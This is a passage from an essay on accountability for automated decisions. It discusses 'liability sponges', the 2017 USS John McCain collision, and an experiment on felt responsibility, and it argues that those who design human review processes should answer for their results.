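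Crootof and colleagues similarly think it can be legitimate to hold a person responsible if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise the person may be a "liability sponge", Elish and Tim Hwang's term for someone who absorbs the blame.

Blaming that person can also leave the fault in place. In 2017 the US destroyer John McCain collided with another ship after a confusing navigation system let sailors transfer steering control without realising it. Ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues report that the Navy charged the captain with homicide but later set aside almost $500 million to fit its destroyers with an altered version of the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes several disasters in which organisations likewise held operators responsible and never examined whether the technology suited the task.

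Asking someone to sign off on a decision they cannot change may not even make them more careful. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had a choice. The experiment measured how people felt and not how well they would review a decision, but it gives little reason to expect people to feel accountable for an outcome they had no real part in choosing.

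The case for accountability is therefore much stronger for the people who design the review than for a reviewer who can't refuse. Whoever sets the reviewers' time, tools and targets can change the review's results and can fairly answer for them. That person could sign a statement of how many seeded errors the review caught and how many refusals stood. The loan officer could still sign the rejection letter as the applicant's contact, as long as the bank didn't record that signature as a decision.
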